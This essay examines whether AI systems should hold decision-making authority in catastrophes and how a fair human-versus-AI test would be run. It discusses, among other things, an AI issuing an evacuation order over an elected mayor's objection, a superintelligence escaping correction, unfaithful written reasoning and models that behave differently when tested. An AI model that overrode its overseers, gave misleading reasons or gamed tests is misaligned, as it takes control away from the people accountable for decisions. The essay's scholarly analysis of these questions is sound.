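Even if an AI system decided better than the people in charge, and there were good evidence of it, somebody would still need the right to order a lockdown or an evacuation. In a bomb threat, for example, the police would take command rather than the university's planners. Philosophers disagree about whether deciding better is enough to give anyone the right to issue such orders.

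### Knowing best and being in charge

The American philosopher David Estlund thinks that making better decisions does not by itself give anyone authority over others, and this would seem to apply to a machine too. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) starts from an ancient comparison between politics and medicine. Nobody would settle a life-or-death medical question by a vote, which seems to favour rule by experts. But a doctor may operate because the patient has consented, and most people have never consented to their government's authority. The expert/boss fallacy, as Estlund calls it, is to conclude that people who are right about what should be done may therefore command everyone else.

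Estlund's main reason for denying that wisdom gives someone a right to rule is that other people may not recognise who is wise. Suppose one religion is true, so that its believers know best what a government should do. People outside that religion would hardly accept that its believers may rule them. Estlund concludes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, including some mistaken ones. He excludes other views, such as the view that one race has a right to rule the rest. If a resident has looked at a machine's record and still doubts its wisdom, her view would probably count as qualified, so the machine could be wise and still have no right to command her.

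Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If fairness were enough, a government could decide by tossing a coin. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner just because he is sure the jury made a mistake. The verdict binds him partly because trials tend to find the truth. Laws likewise bind people, within limits, even when the laws are wrong, because democracy does better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept. Estlund admits that more accurate procedures may exist. A superintelligent AI could be one of them and still lack authority under his theory.

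Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's requirement would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. Whether Mulligan is right depends on which objections count as qualified, and Estlund does not give a complete list.

Viehoff rejects rule by experts without relying on the requirement. In *Authority and Expertise*, he argues that an expert's authority can make up for other people's unreliable judgement, but only if a policy of obeying the expert doesn't expose them to much the same problem. Residents who can't judge the risk of a flood may be no better at judging which of two AI systems to obey, or at noticing that a system faces conditions it has never met before. This objection is harder to avoid than Estlund's, because it should trouble even someone who cares only about results.

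### The case that outcomes justify authority

Some philosophers care only about results when they ask who should hold power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* calls them pure instrumentalists. One of them, Richard Arneson, argues that power over a person can be justified only by how well it protects that person's interests or rights. On this view, a vote has no value apart from the decisions it leads to, and a machine should hold power if it would protect people better than an elected government.

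In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent rule and that universal suffrage violates it. He thinks that in most cases only citizens with enough political competence should vote. He concedes that restricting the vote seems to break the requirement that political power be acceptable to all qualified points of view, but thinks it less unjust than the present system. A resident below a failing dam could make a similar complaint about incompetent rule if a frightened mayor ignored a much better decision-maker.

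The instrumentalist case is stronger when more lives are at stake. It would be hard to defend a wrong decision to the families of 10,000 victims by saying that the right people made it.

But instrumentalists need not favour the machine. The encyclopedia quotes the economist Amartya Sen as saying that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Politicians who face elections have a reason to notice hunger. The philosopher John Dewey argued that experts need the public to tell them where the problems are, much as the university's planners had to point out that graduates bring their families. A machine that replaced an elected government would need another way to learn about such problems and another reason to act on them.

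Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would consider moral arguments explicitly and sometimes change their priorities as a result. This would avoid making today's moral mistakes permanent, but it also makes consent harder, because people who authorised a system with one set of priorities might later be subject to another.

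*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* accepts that the most popular objections to rule by the knowledgeable fail against an AI that decides better than any person or group. One common objection is that human experts tend to come from similar backgrounds and share the same biases. A machine has no social class, though its training data might still favour one. The paper's own objection is that a people ruled by an AI would have too little opportunity to achieve anything morally important together. Such a people might never achieve something like the Montreal Protocol. That would be a loss, but a small one compared with thousands of avoidable deaths.

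### Authority in an emergency

Estlund's theory allows for authority without consent in emergencies. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) imagines a plane crash after which a flight attendant, trying to help the injured, tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks this is wrong, and that a wrongful refusal doesn't release Joe, so he is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. The attendant keeps her authority even if she makes modest mistakes. If she sends Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks they should secure drinking water first, he should still get the bandages unless the stakes are especially high.

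The flight attendant has authority partly because her training and position make her likely to lead well. The same might be true of an AI system connected to every gauge on a dam, so under Estlund's argument residents could have a duty to obey its order to leave. But passengers recognise a flight attendant's uniform and know roughly what training it stands for. Without an equally public reason to trust the machine, residents would not be clearly wrong to refuse.

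A good record could provide that reason. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its performance for themselves. By this standard, a machine's authority would depend on the kind of catastrophe. Anyone can compare a hurricane forecast with where the storm went, so a system could earn obedience over many storms. No system could earn it in the same way for nuclear crises, because none has a record in real ones.

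An instrumentalist needs no special rule for emergencies but must consider whether people will obey. In the earlier dam example, the mayor should give the evacuation order because more people would obey the mayor. But if the mayor refuses and everyone stays, the expected toll is 150, compared with about 80 if the machine gives the order, so an instrumentalist would want the machine to give it over the mayor's objection. Estlund would first ask whether the residents would be wrong to reject the machine's authority.

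A flight attendant's command ends when the rescuers arrive, but emergency powers often outlast the emergency. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that they tend to become normal and to expand. The pressure to extend them would be especially strong with a superintelligent AI, since it would by definition do almost any other job better than humans too, and after a successful evacuation someone would suggest letting it run the reservoirs, for example.

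A legislature could limit this danger by authorising the system in advance, for named emergencies and a fixed period. An evacuation order would then get its authority from a procedure that citizens had chosen, as a verdict gets its authority from a trial. This is probably the most promising way for a machine's decision to count as a collective one, because people could spend months debating the rule before an emergency left them no time to discuss a particular order.

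### Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose the machine orders the evacuation, ten patients die on the road, and the dam holds. The patients' families will want someone to answer for it. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that people can see what the decision-maker did and why, that some forum can demand a justification, and that bad performance has consequences. A machine could meet the first two conditions by keeping a complete record and answering an inquiry's questions, but the third is harder to meet. Engineers could retrain the machine or switch it off, which might protect the next town but would not punish anyone.

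In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) uses Aristotle to argue that a machine can't be responsible at all. Aristotle holds people responsible for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. Yang thinks a sufficiently advanced machine could act voluntarily, because it could deliberate about what to do and how to do it. But acting knowingly requires grasping the act's moral importance, and Yang argues that people grasp this partly through fear, pity and shame. A machine without such feelings would not be responsible, however well it deliberated.

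If Yang is right, the responsibility must fall on people, such as the engineers, the legislators who authorised the system and the official who let its order stand. Each could blame the others. A law could prevent this by making one office answer for every order the system gives, much as ministers answer for mistakes by civil servants they have never met. This would not satisfy someone who thinks that only the maker of a choice can deserve blame for it, but the families would at least have somebody to question.

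Democracies already give power to unelected bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts. Rost explains that this works because the public's representatives can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. The representatives could lose that ability if a machine understood them far better than they understood it.

Rost tests a superintelligent authority with a limited role against six conditions. It must be legitimate, accountable, open to correction or shutdown, non-dominating, limited in scope and resilient under stress. Rost finds structural failures in four of these. Better institutions might fix the failures of scope and resilience, but the failures of legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. Citizens could not follow the machine's reasons, so it could not justify its rule to them. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of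 freedom, anyone with an unchecked power to interfere in people's lives dominates them, so even a perfectly kind superintelligence would dominate the people it ruled.

Rost treats every condition as necessary but admits that existing institutions don't fully meet them either. To help end the missile crisis, Kennedy made a trade that he hid from the public and most of his advisers. Few people would say he should have risked war to be transparent, but he still had to face elections and a Congress that understood him well. Rost's most worrying point is that with a superintelligence the safeguards would weaken together. A court, an auditor and a newspaper normally catch different mistakes, but if they all have to understand the machine first, they may all fail at once.

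### Reasons that people can check

Oscar Delaney has argued that people should prefer AIs whose reasoning they can check to AIs with wise but opaque intuitions. If a system recommends closing the schools and shows that it took a crucial figure from influenza, an epidemiologist can challenge that figure. If it offers only a strong intuition that the schools should close, the minister can obey or ignore it but can't correct it. Checkable reasoning would also give an inquiry something to examine and doubtful residents something to accept or reject.

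Opacity may matter less than this suggests. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that opacity makes rule by algorithms illegitimate, but *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that it does so only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For example, a family in quarantine may have a right to appeal, which they can hardly use without knowing why the order applies to them. An opaque order for a whole town to spend six hours on higher ground might not violate any such right.

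A more serious reply is that insisting on reasons may mean discarding the better judgement. Suppose an opaque system is right 90% of the time and a checkable one 80%. Human checkers correct half of the checkable system's mistakes but also overturn 5% of its correct answers. The checked decisions are then right 86% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5), so the town would do better to trust the opaque system. If the checkers corrected four mistakes in five, the figure would rise to 92% and the checkable system would be the better choice.

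Those checking a superintelligence's decisions might catch very few of its mistakes. They might also approve written reasoning that had little to do with how the machine reached its decision.

But people can know that an opaque system is right 90% of the time only if it has a track record. In a nuclear crisis or the first weeks of an unfamiliar epidemic, there is no such record, and people have little to judge a system by except the reasons it gives. Delaney's preference is therefore most convincing for unprecedented catastrophes, provided there is time to check those reasons.

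The dam example shows how little time there may be to check a decision. Suppose that the 15% risk is spread evenly over the nine hours before noon, and that residents can leave as soon as they get the order. Evacuating at once would lead to 10 expected deaths. Engineers could instead spend an hour finding out for certain whether the dam will fail, and evacuate only if it will. But there is a 1.7% chance that the dam fails during that hour with everyone at home, so waiting would lead to about 18 expected deaths. Even a perfect check is worth making only if it takes less than about half an hour. When there is even less time than that, people have to check the system beforehand.

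### Deference and the loss of practical wisdom

Even a machine that was always right could do harm if people stopped judging for themselves. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman base this worry on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom through practice. Managers learn to weigh the details of a case by deciding whom to hire, and bankers by deciding who should get a loan. If machines take over these decisions, people will lose the habit of judging. They will also live less well, because good judgement is part of a good human life.

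The worry applies indirectly to catastrophes. Hardly anyone gets to practise on pandemics, so ministers rely on judgement they developed on budgets, strikes and hospital closures. If machines had handled all of those, a minister would face a pandemic with almost no practice and would struggle to notice that the machine's advice was wrong. Eisikovits and Feldman argue from Aristotle and do not measure how much judgement people lose, so the size of the danger is unknown.

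They also consider a powerful objection. If a machine treats people more fairly, it seems selfish to give them worse decisions so that officials can exercise their wisdom. They answer that people value other things besides outcomes, and that the loss of skill could spread to private life. They ask for a serious public discussion of whether the better outcomes are worth what would be lost. In a catastrophe they often would be, because people shouldn't die so that officials can practice making decisions.

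Cheng-hung Tsai, who has defended the possibility of artificial wisdom, and Hsiu-lin Ku imagine a superintelligence with no technical flaws and no wish to harm anyone. Bostrom had suggested that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be truer than theirs. Tsai and Ku think complete deference even to such a machine would stop people from using their reason, and they recommend heeding it instead. A minister, for example, would first reach her own view, then study the machine's advice and reasons, and treat any disagreement as a sign that she may be mistaken.

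Having a minister weigh the machine's advice before deciding would preserve the practice of human decision-making, but it might rarely change the decision. Suppose there are two options, the machine picks the better one 95% of the time and the minister 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 32% of the time, and the machine will be right in 89% of those disagreements, so a sensible minister would nearly always accept its choice. Weighing the advice would still be useful training, but an emergency may not allow time for it.

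Yang is more optimistic and expects people to stay involved because machines cannot bear responsibility. An official who must answer for a decision has a reason to think about it, and may become wiser by arguing with the machine. But responsibility can also make people defer. During Covid-19, British ministers protected themselves by saying they were following the science, and an official who follows a machine known to be reliable has an even better excuse.

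### Nine advisers or one adviser nine times

Asking several advisers is one protection against a wrong one. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved the theorem now called the jury theorem, which applies to voters choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes sincerely and makes mistakes independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows.

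Suppose a government asks nine independent advisers whether to evacuate, and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly *k* are right is the number of ways to choose *k* advisers from nine, multiplied by 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ. For five advisers this is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 17%. Adding the chances for six through nine gives about 90%, so the majority is much more reliable than any single adviser.

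Nine copies of one model that make the same errors are right together or wrong together, so their majority is right only 70% of the time. If only some of the advisers rely on the same model, the result falls in between:

| Advisers who repeat the same model's answer | Chance that the majority of nine is right |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Three | 82% |
| Five or more | 70% |

Once five of the nine repeat the model's answer, they always form a majority and the other four might as well go home.

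The same arithmetic applies to governments that consult the same model in a pandemic. If nine governments each had an independent adviser who was right 70% of the time, the chance that all nine would get bad advice would be about one in 50,000. If they all used one model that was also right 70% of the time, it would be 30%. They would also be unable to learn from one another, because no country would try a different policy.

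Their agreement would also be misleading. If nothing else favoured either option, nine independent advisers who all agreed would be right about 99.95% of the time, but nine identical copies would be right only 70% of the time. A minister who didn't know that the other governments had asked the same model would be far too confident. Real systems fall between these extremes. Copies of one model can give different answers, as the simulated mayors did, and different models can share errors learned from similar data.

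The theorem doesn't automatically support relying on human voters either. Voters read the same newspapers and persuade one another, so their mistakes aren't independent. Estlund also doubts that they are always better than a coin toss, since a society with systematic racial prejudice could be wrong about race nearly every time. If each of nine independent advisers is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 27% of the time, so consulting more people makes a correct decision less likely.

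The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy with a different argument, that a varied group can outperform a group of the ablest individuals because its members see a problem in different ways. Critics dispute the mathematical result she relies on, and Rost points out that nobody has settled whether it holds against a machine that thinks unlike any human group. Her argument still gives governments a reason to consult both people and a range of models, even if one model is the best on average.

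### What happens when people know the adviser is a machine

People often judge advice partly by its source. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 642 people considered the New York Times dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said they would prefer advice from an AI such as ChatGPT over a human expert's 27.4% of the time. A second group read GPT-4's advice and the columnist's, with the sources named, and found GPT-4's more useful 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same advice without the sources and found GPT-4's more useful 53.7% of the time.

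The first group chose between advisers and the second between pieces of advice, so the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may not mean that reading the advice won people over. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice, and the researchers assigned people at random, so the difference between them shows that naming the sources lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points. The label did not make most people reject advice they would otherwise prefer.

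*A moral Turing test* found a similar prejudice with older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants read moral judgements and their justifications, guessed whether a person or a machine had written them, and said whether they agreed. They guessed correctly 64% to 71% of the time. Overall, they agreed less with judgements they believed came from a machine, regardless of the real source. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, they agreed more with the machine's answers than with the human ones, but tended to attribute the answers they agreed with to people.

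The researchers didn't assign the beliefs, so part of this pattern may have arisen because some participants disliked an answer first and then decided that a machine must have written it. Participants also tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs and benefits in words such as "lives" and "save". That could be a problem in a catastrophe, since the natural justification for an evacuation is that it will save lives.

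Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people consider an AI's arguments before revealing the source, though they warn that this raises questions about manipulation. Hiding the source altogether might get more people out of a dangerous valley. But on Estlund's view it wouldn't give the machine any authority, because people can't accept a machine's right to command them if they don't know a machine is giving the orders. It could also lead to deaths later if residents found out and stopped believing official warnings.

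These experiments show how readily people accept advice, not how wise the advice is. Naming GPT-4 as the author changed how popular its advice was without changing the advice's quality. The researchers also didn't ask anyone in either experiment to obey a machine. Someone who likes a chatbot's advice about a family quarrel might still refuse to evacuate on its orders.

### Pledges to keep humans in control

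In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Both are political statements, and inspectors cannot verify whether governments follow them.

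The wording matters because a leader may have only minutes to decide. The 2022 pledge covers the information that reaches the leader, so it seems to require someone in Petrov's position, who can doubt a warning before passing it on. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A president could honour it by personally approving a strike that a machine had recommended, with no time to check the reasons.

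Neither pledge is evidence that people would decide more wisely than a machine. A government might expect a machine to make fewer mistakes and still promise to keep it out of the decision, because the government wants an identifiable person to be held responsible for a nuclear strike, or because its rivals would fear a machine that could order one.

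## What a fair test of the claim would require

A fair test would put both people and machines through many new crises, and both sides of the argument would have to say beforehand what result would prove them wrong. Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. The Taiwan wargame included 48 expert teams but covered only one crisis.

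### Predictions that could fail

People who say that machines cannot match human judgement in a crisis should expect every AI system to make more disastrous decisions than good human teams when both face an unfamiliar crisis, with the widest gap when nobody has pointed out which facts matter. A single system that made clearly fewer disastrous decisions than those teams in a repeatable test would prove them wrong, even if it wasn't superintelligent.

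Even if the machine decided well in the test, some skeptics would reply that it still wasn't wise, but that would not show that its decisions were bad. Anyone who thinks a lack of wisdom leads to worse decisions should say before the test in which kinds of crisis they expect to see this.

The opposite view, that a sufficiently advanced AI could decide more wisely than humans, is harder to refute because it doesn't specify when such an AI will exist. Whenever a system fails, defenders of the view can wait for the next one. They should therefore predict that as AI systems get better at forecasting and planning, their rate of disastrous decisions in unfamiliar crises will fall, eventually below that of good human teams. If several generations of AI improved greatly at everything else while their rate stayed at 15% and the human rate was 10%, that would be strong evidence against the view, though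 it wouldn't strictly refute it. Its defenders also think the human record is easy to beat. They would be wrong about this if well-prepared teams made a disastrous decision in only one new crisis in 1,000, and Britain's failures in 2020 would then look more like poor preparation than a limit of human judgement.

A single test result is weak evidence for or against the claim. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, with one who knows it but fails from anxiety. It argues that researchers testing language models often consider the first possibility but hardly ever the second. *Just aware enough* (2026) adds that isolated successes don't establish an ability to cope with variation and change, the ability that matters most in a catastrophe.

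### Why a good decision can end badly

In the earlier dam example, evacuating the town was the better decision, because it would kill about 10 people, while staying carried a 15% chance of killing 1,000. But there is an 85% chance that the dam holds, and then a mayor who stayed put would look wiser than one whose evacuation killed ten people and saved nobody. Even after ten such crises, there is about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that no dam has failed. A mayor who never evacuates would then have lost nobody, and one who always evacuates would have lost about 100 people. Yet the expected loss over ten crises is 1,500 people for never evacuating and about 100 for always evacuating.

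People don't properly allow for luck when they judge decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same facts in both cases.

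*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among people who said that the outcome shouldn't count. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, used a harsher version, in which the operation that failed had a 2% risk of death and the one that succeeded had an 8% risk. People still rated the decision to perform the safer operation lower, at 0.88 against 1.66.

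Outcome bias affects how societies learn from catastrophes. Baron and Hershey remark that societies don't usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. The bias would also distort a comparison between humans and machines. Voters would re-elect a mayor whose decision turned out well by luck, but an AI system that ordered one unnecessary evacuation might never be used again.

Outcomes are useful evidence when there are enough of them. *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (2020), which tested people at steering an oil drill through rock, notes that a weak strategy can easily produce a good result on a single well, which takes 14 decisions. Over many wells, the results should reflect the quality of the decisions. Few leaders face even two catastrophes, so a test must also judge their decisions in some other way.

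### Running the comparison

The organisers should first set the standard for judging answers. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal. For each scenario, a panel of two specialists, two representatives of the people affected and two ethical or institutional reviewers would decide which responses are acceptable. A second team would look for flaws in the panel's rules, and the organisers would then freeze the rules. If reasonable people disagreed about values, each answer would get a separate score under each set of assumptions, so an early school reopening might pass under one set and fail under another.

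The panel also has to define a disastrous decision. Piran's list of critical failures would serve fairly well. It includes leaving out a known serious risk, taking an irreversible step when a reversible one would work in time, and sticking to a recommendation after new evidence has ruled it out.

Writers should then invent crises after the model's training has ended, because the training data may include how a real one turned out. The briefings should be as untidy as real ones. Snoswell and colleagues want tests to use unfiltered streams of information instead of scenarios that point out the moral issues. The crisis should also change during the test. An engineer's report of a crack in the dam ought to change the decision, but a governor's later repeating an old demand more forcefully ought not to. In Piran's example, an adviser decides at six stages whether a research file may be published.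 An adviser who always refused would be right at three of the six stages, but would respond correctly to only one of the three changes that mattered.

The AI and the humans need the same briefing, instructions and time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in experiments often get practice rounds while models get none, so the organisers should give practice to both or neither. The time limit should be set in clock time, even though a machine can do far more in an hour, because in a real flood both would face the same deadline.

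The AI should be compared with experienced teams using their usual maps, telephones and specialists, because the claim concerns the people who would actually be in charge in a crisis. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI, which is sensible for measuring general intelligence but not for testing this claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks researchers to publish any important differences between the human and AI tests, which would let readers see whether the human side was at a disadvantage.

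A fair test would let human teams use their usual tools, which increasingly include AI. Hurricane forecasters already rely on it, so taking it away would make the human side artificially weak. The organisers could compare three groups: teams with their usual tools, the AI system alone, and similar teams advised by that system. If the advised teams did best, the result would favour keeping people involved, but it would not show that people could match the system without its advice.

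Each scenario needs several human teams and several runs of the model. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations were on questions where it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run, so a single run could have been very misleading. Teams and models should also write their own orders rather than choose from a list. When the researchers repeated some arms-control questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

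The judges shouldn't know whose decision they are reading. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) is a good model. Its evaluators didn't know the hypothesis, which system had produced a transcript, or that the transcripts came in pairs, and the researchers removed formatting that might have identified a system. Even then, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) warns that the way an answer cites its sources may reveal which system wrote it. An editor could rewrite every decision in the same plain style, but would have to keep differences that matter in an emergency, such as whether the answer gives a clear order.

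Johnson and colleagues argue that a test of wisdom must judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. The judges should score the reasoning before they learn what happened. Piran would have them rate seven things, including how well the decision fits the evidence, whether it considers everyone affected, and whether it allows for delayed effects. The overall score is the lowest of the seven ratings, so an adviser who handled evidence well 90% of the time but delayed effects only 75% of the time could score no more than 75. This rule is harsh but suitable for catastrophes. In a pandemic, for example, excellent epidemiology doesn't make up for overlooking care homes.

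An adviser's written reasons may have had little to do with its decision. To check, researchers can remove a piece of evidence the adviser cited and see whether the decision changes. They can rerun the scenario with the same model, but would need a new human team because the first can't forget what it has read.

The organisers can avoid rewarding luck by running each decision through many possible futures, with the dam failing in 15% of them, and averaging the outcome scores. Piran proposes something similar but hasn't yet run the full test, which would compare AI systems only with one another.

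### How many crises the test would need

Suppose human teams make disastrous decisions in 10% of crises and an AI system in 5%. That would be a very important difference, but a small test could easily miss it. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, which is the usual significance level. The number of crises needed on each side is then

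*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ 0.05²

Here 0.075 is the average of the two rates, 0.925 is one minus that average, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. The answer is about 435. Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007), in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, use the same rates for repeat operations on broken ankles and get 433 because they round more.

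Real crises are far too rare for such a test. The International Crisis Behavior project's *Version 16* dataset covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, about five a year, and most were not catastrophes. The table shows how long a test would take if governments tossed a coin in every such crisis to decide whether people or a machine should handle it. The figures for the two largest differences come from MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*.

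| Rates of disastrous decisions | Crises needed on each side | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 64 | 26 |
| 20% and 10% | 201 | 82 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | 177 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 | about 1,900 |

No government would toss that coin, and the AI system would be obsolete long before the test ended. The last row also shows that the test gets harder as both sides get better. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) found the same problem with self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

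A quicker test is whether a system meets a fixed standard, such as making disastrous decisions in fewer than 5% of crises. A system that got through 59 varied crises without a disastrous decision would probably meet that standard, since a system with a rate of exactly 5% would get through all 59 only about one time in 20 (0.95⁵⁹). But this wouldn't show that the system is better than people, who might also get through all 59.

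Simulated crises make the comparison feasible because both sides can face the same ones. Suppose the machine made disastrous decisions in 5% of crises and people did in 10%. If the machine failed only in crises where the people did too, about 160 scenarios would be enough to detect the difference. If the two sides' failures were unrelated, the test would need about 440. The scenarios would have to differ from one another, because a system that misunderstood one flood would probably fail every time that flood was repeated, and the repeats would reveal little about how often it fails in other crises.

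### Substitutes for real catastrophes

Exercises can supply enough cases for a comparison, but the players know that nobody will die. That may make people more reckless than they would be in a real catastrophe, or calmer, which would make their judgment look better than it is. Exercise writers also can't include a danger that nobody has imagined. An exercise written for British ministers in 2015, for example, would probably have tested them on influenza rather than on a coronavirus like the one that reached Britain in 2020.

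Near misses could serve as test cases because they involve real fear and real instruments. Researchers could give an AI system the information that Stanislav Petrov had in 1983, but any current model has been trained on accounts that say the alarm was false. Incidents that are still secret would make a better test, if an archive let researchers test a model before it published the files. Even then, there would be few cases, and none would be a crisis that ended in disaster.

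Smaller emergencies are much more common than catastrophes. Hospitals, fire services and flood agencies make urgent decisions every day and soon learn the results. A system's failure to handle ordinary floods is a good reason not to trust it with a pandemic. Success is weaker evidence, because ordinary floods resemble earlier floods and seldom force anyone to weigh thousands of lives against a whole country's schooling.

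Researchers could also record a system's advice during real emergencies without showing it to the people in charge. The system would face real confusion and a situation that nobody had written about, and it could do no harm. But researchers would see only the results of the officials' decisions. If the officials and the system agreed in 80 emergencies out of 100, only the other 20 could show which was better, and in those cases nobody would know what the system's advice would have led to. Researchers would need a model to estimate that, as they did to estimate what would have happened if Britain had locked down earlier, and critics would dispute the model.

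Recording the system's advice during real emergencies is more useful if the system also has to forecast what will happen under each option. If a minister keeps the schools closed, researchers can score the forecast for closed schools, even if the system recommended opening them. They can't test the forecast for open schools, but they would have little reason to trust it if the system was often wrong about closed ones. The best test would probably combine recorded advice with large exercises, which would supply enough cases, and use the real emergencies to check whether the exercises were realistic.

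### Recognising wisdom greater than one's own

Human judges can recognise a mistake they understand, but if a machine's judgement were better than theirs, they might mark its best decisions as errors. Johnson and colleagues think no advance test can replace real-world experience, so they want AI to be introduced slowly.

A fair test could ask people later whether they regret rejecting the machine's advice. Residents who refused to move a hospital out of a flood plain might later wish they had. Regret is useful evidence about values because people sometimes discover what they care about only after losing it. But outcome bias will distort their answers, since people also regret reasonable decisions that turned out badly through bad luck. Those who died can't be asked, and a persuasive machine might change people's minds without being right. It would help to show the original briefing to new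 judges who have lived through similar events but don't know how this one ended. If they favoured the advice more than the first judges did, experience had probably taught them something that the machine had already taken into account.

Predictions are easier to check. Suppose a system makes ten independent predictions. The best human experts give each one a 20% chance, and eight come true. If the experts' probabilities had been right, the chance of eight or more successes would have been about one in 13,000. The system is evidently better than the experts at predicting these events, and people can recognise this without understanding its reasoning. That gives them some reason to believe its next surprising forecast about the same subject. But its record doesn't show whether it gives the right weight to the patients who would die in an evacuation.

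Debate between AI advisers could help people judge reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves. Suppose one adviser recommends closing the schools, with an argument too long for the minister to follow. A second, rewarded for finding mistakes, replies that the whole argument depends on a figure taken from influenza. The minister can check that figure. Debate works when the disagreement depends on something a person can verify, but it works badly when the right decision requires weighing hundreds of small considerations or when both advisers have learned the same error. The more persuasive adviser may also win when it is wrong.

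Researchers can test how much debate helps by using judges who know less than existing experts. They could have medical students judge debates about patients whose diagnosis specialists have since confirmed, and compare their accuracy with that of students who read only one adviser's opinion. If debate helped students recognise a specialist's judgement, it might also help specialists recognise judgement better than their own. But researchers can't check a value judgement, such as how much a term of schooling is worth, the way they can check a diagnosis. On questions like that, people may never be able to tell whether a machine is wiser than they are or merely disagrees with them.

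### Extrapolating from current models

Nobody can test a superintelligent AI, so all evidence about one comes from weaker systems. A trend supports a prediction best when it rests on many systems, measured in the same way on new problems, and when the prediction doesn't go far beyond the systems tested. Suppose the rate of disastrous decisions fell from 20% to 15%, 11% and 8% over four generations of models. Each rate is about three quarters of the one before, so the next two should be about 6% and 4.5%. That forecast is reasonable, but it is shaky if each rate comes from only 100 crises, because the newest model's true rate could then be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Researchers can check the method by using the older models' rates to predict the newest model's rate before they test that model.

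Extending the same trend line for 20 generations would give a rate of about 0.03%. This assumes that the last mistakes will be as easy to remove as the first. Early improvements might come from reading briefings more carefully, while the remaining disasters might come from wrong priorities, which greater intelligence would not necessarily correct. Trends can also change speed without warning. AI forecasters made no clear progress against professionals for a year, then almost caught up the next.

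If human judges score an AI system's decisions, the scores will stop rising once the decisions are better than the judges can recognise. A sceptic might mistake this plateau for the limit of machine wisdom. Scoring decisions by their average results across simulated futures avoids this ceiling, but those scores are only as reliable as the simulator.

The cause of the trend also matters. If general ability alone predicts good decisions, a far more able system would probably decide far better, but a trend in ability is much weaker evidence of this if wisdom is partly separate. Piran plans to predict the quality of systems' decisions from their ability and several other measures, then check whether adding scores for wise judgement makes the predictions more accurate. This is difficult because models built on the same original model tend to share its faults and so count as one family, and testing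 more scenarios doesn't add families. In a simplified simulation, a study with eight families had only a 51% chance of detecting a modest improvement in prediction, and one with twelve had a 74% chance.

Conduct is the hardest thing to extrapolate. Newer systems may be better at recognising tests, so a falling rate of misconduct in tests may not carry over to a real emergency.
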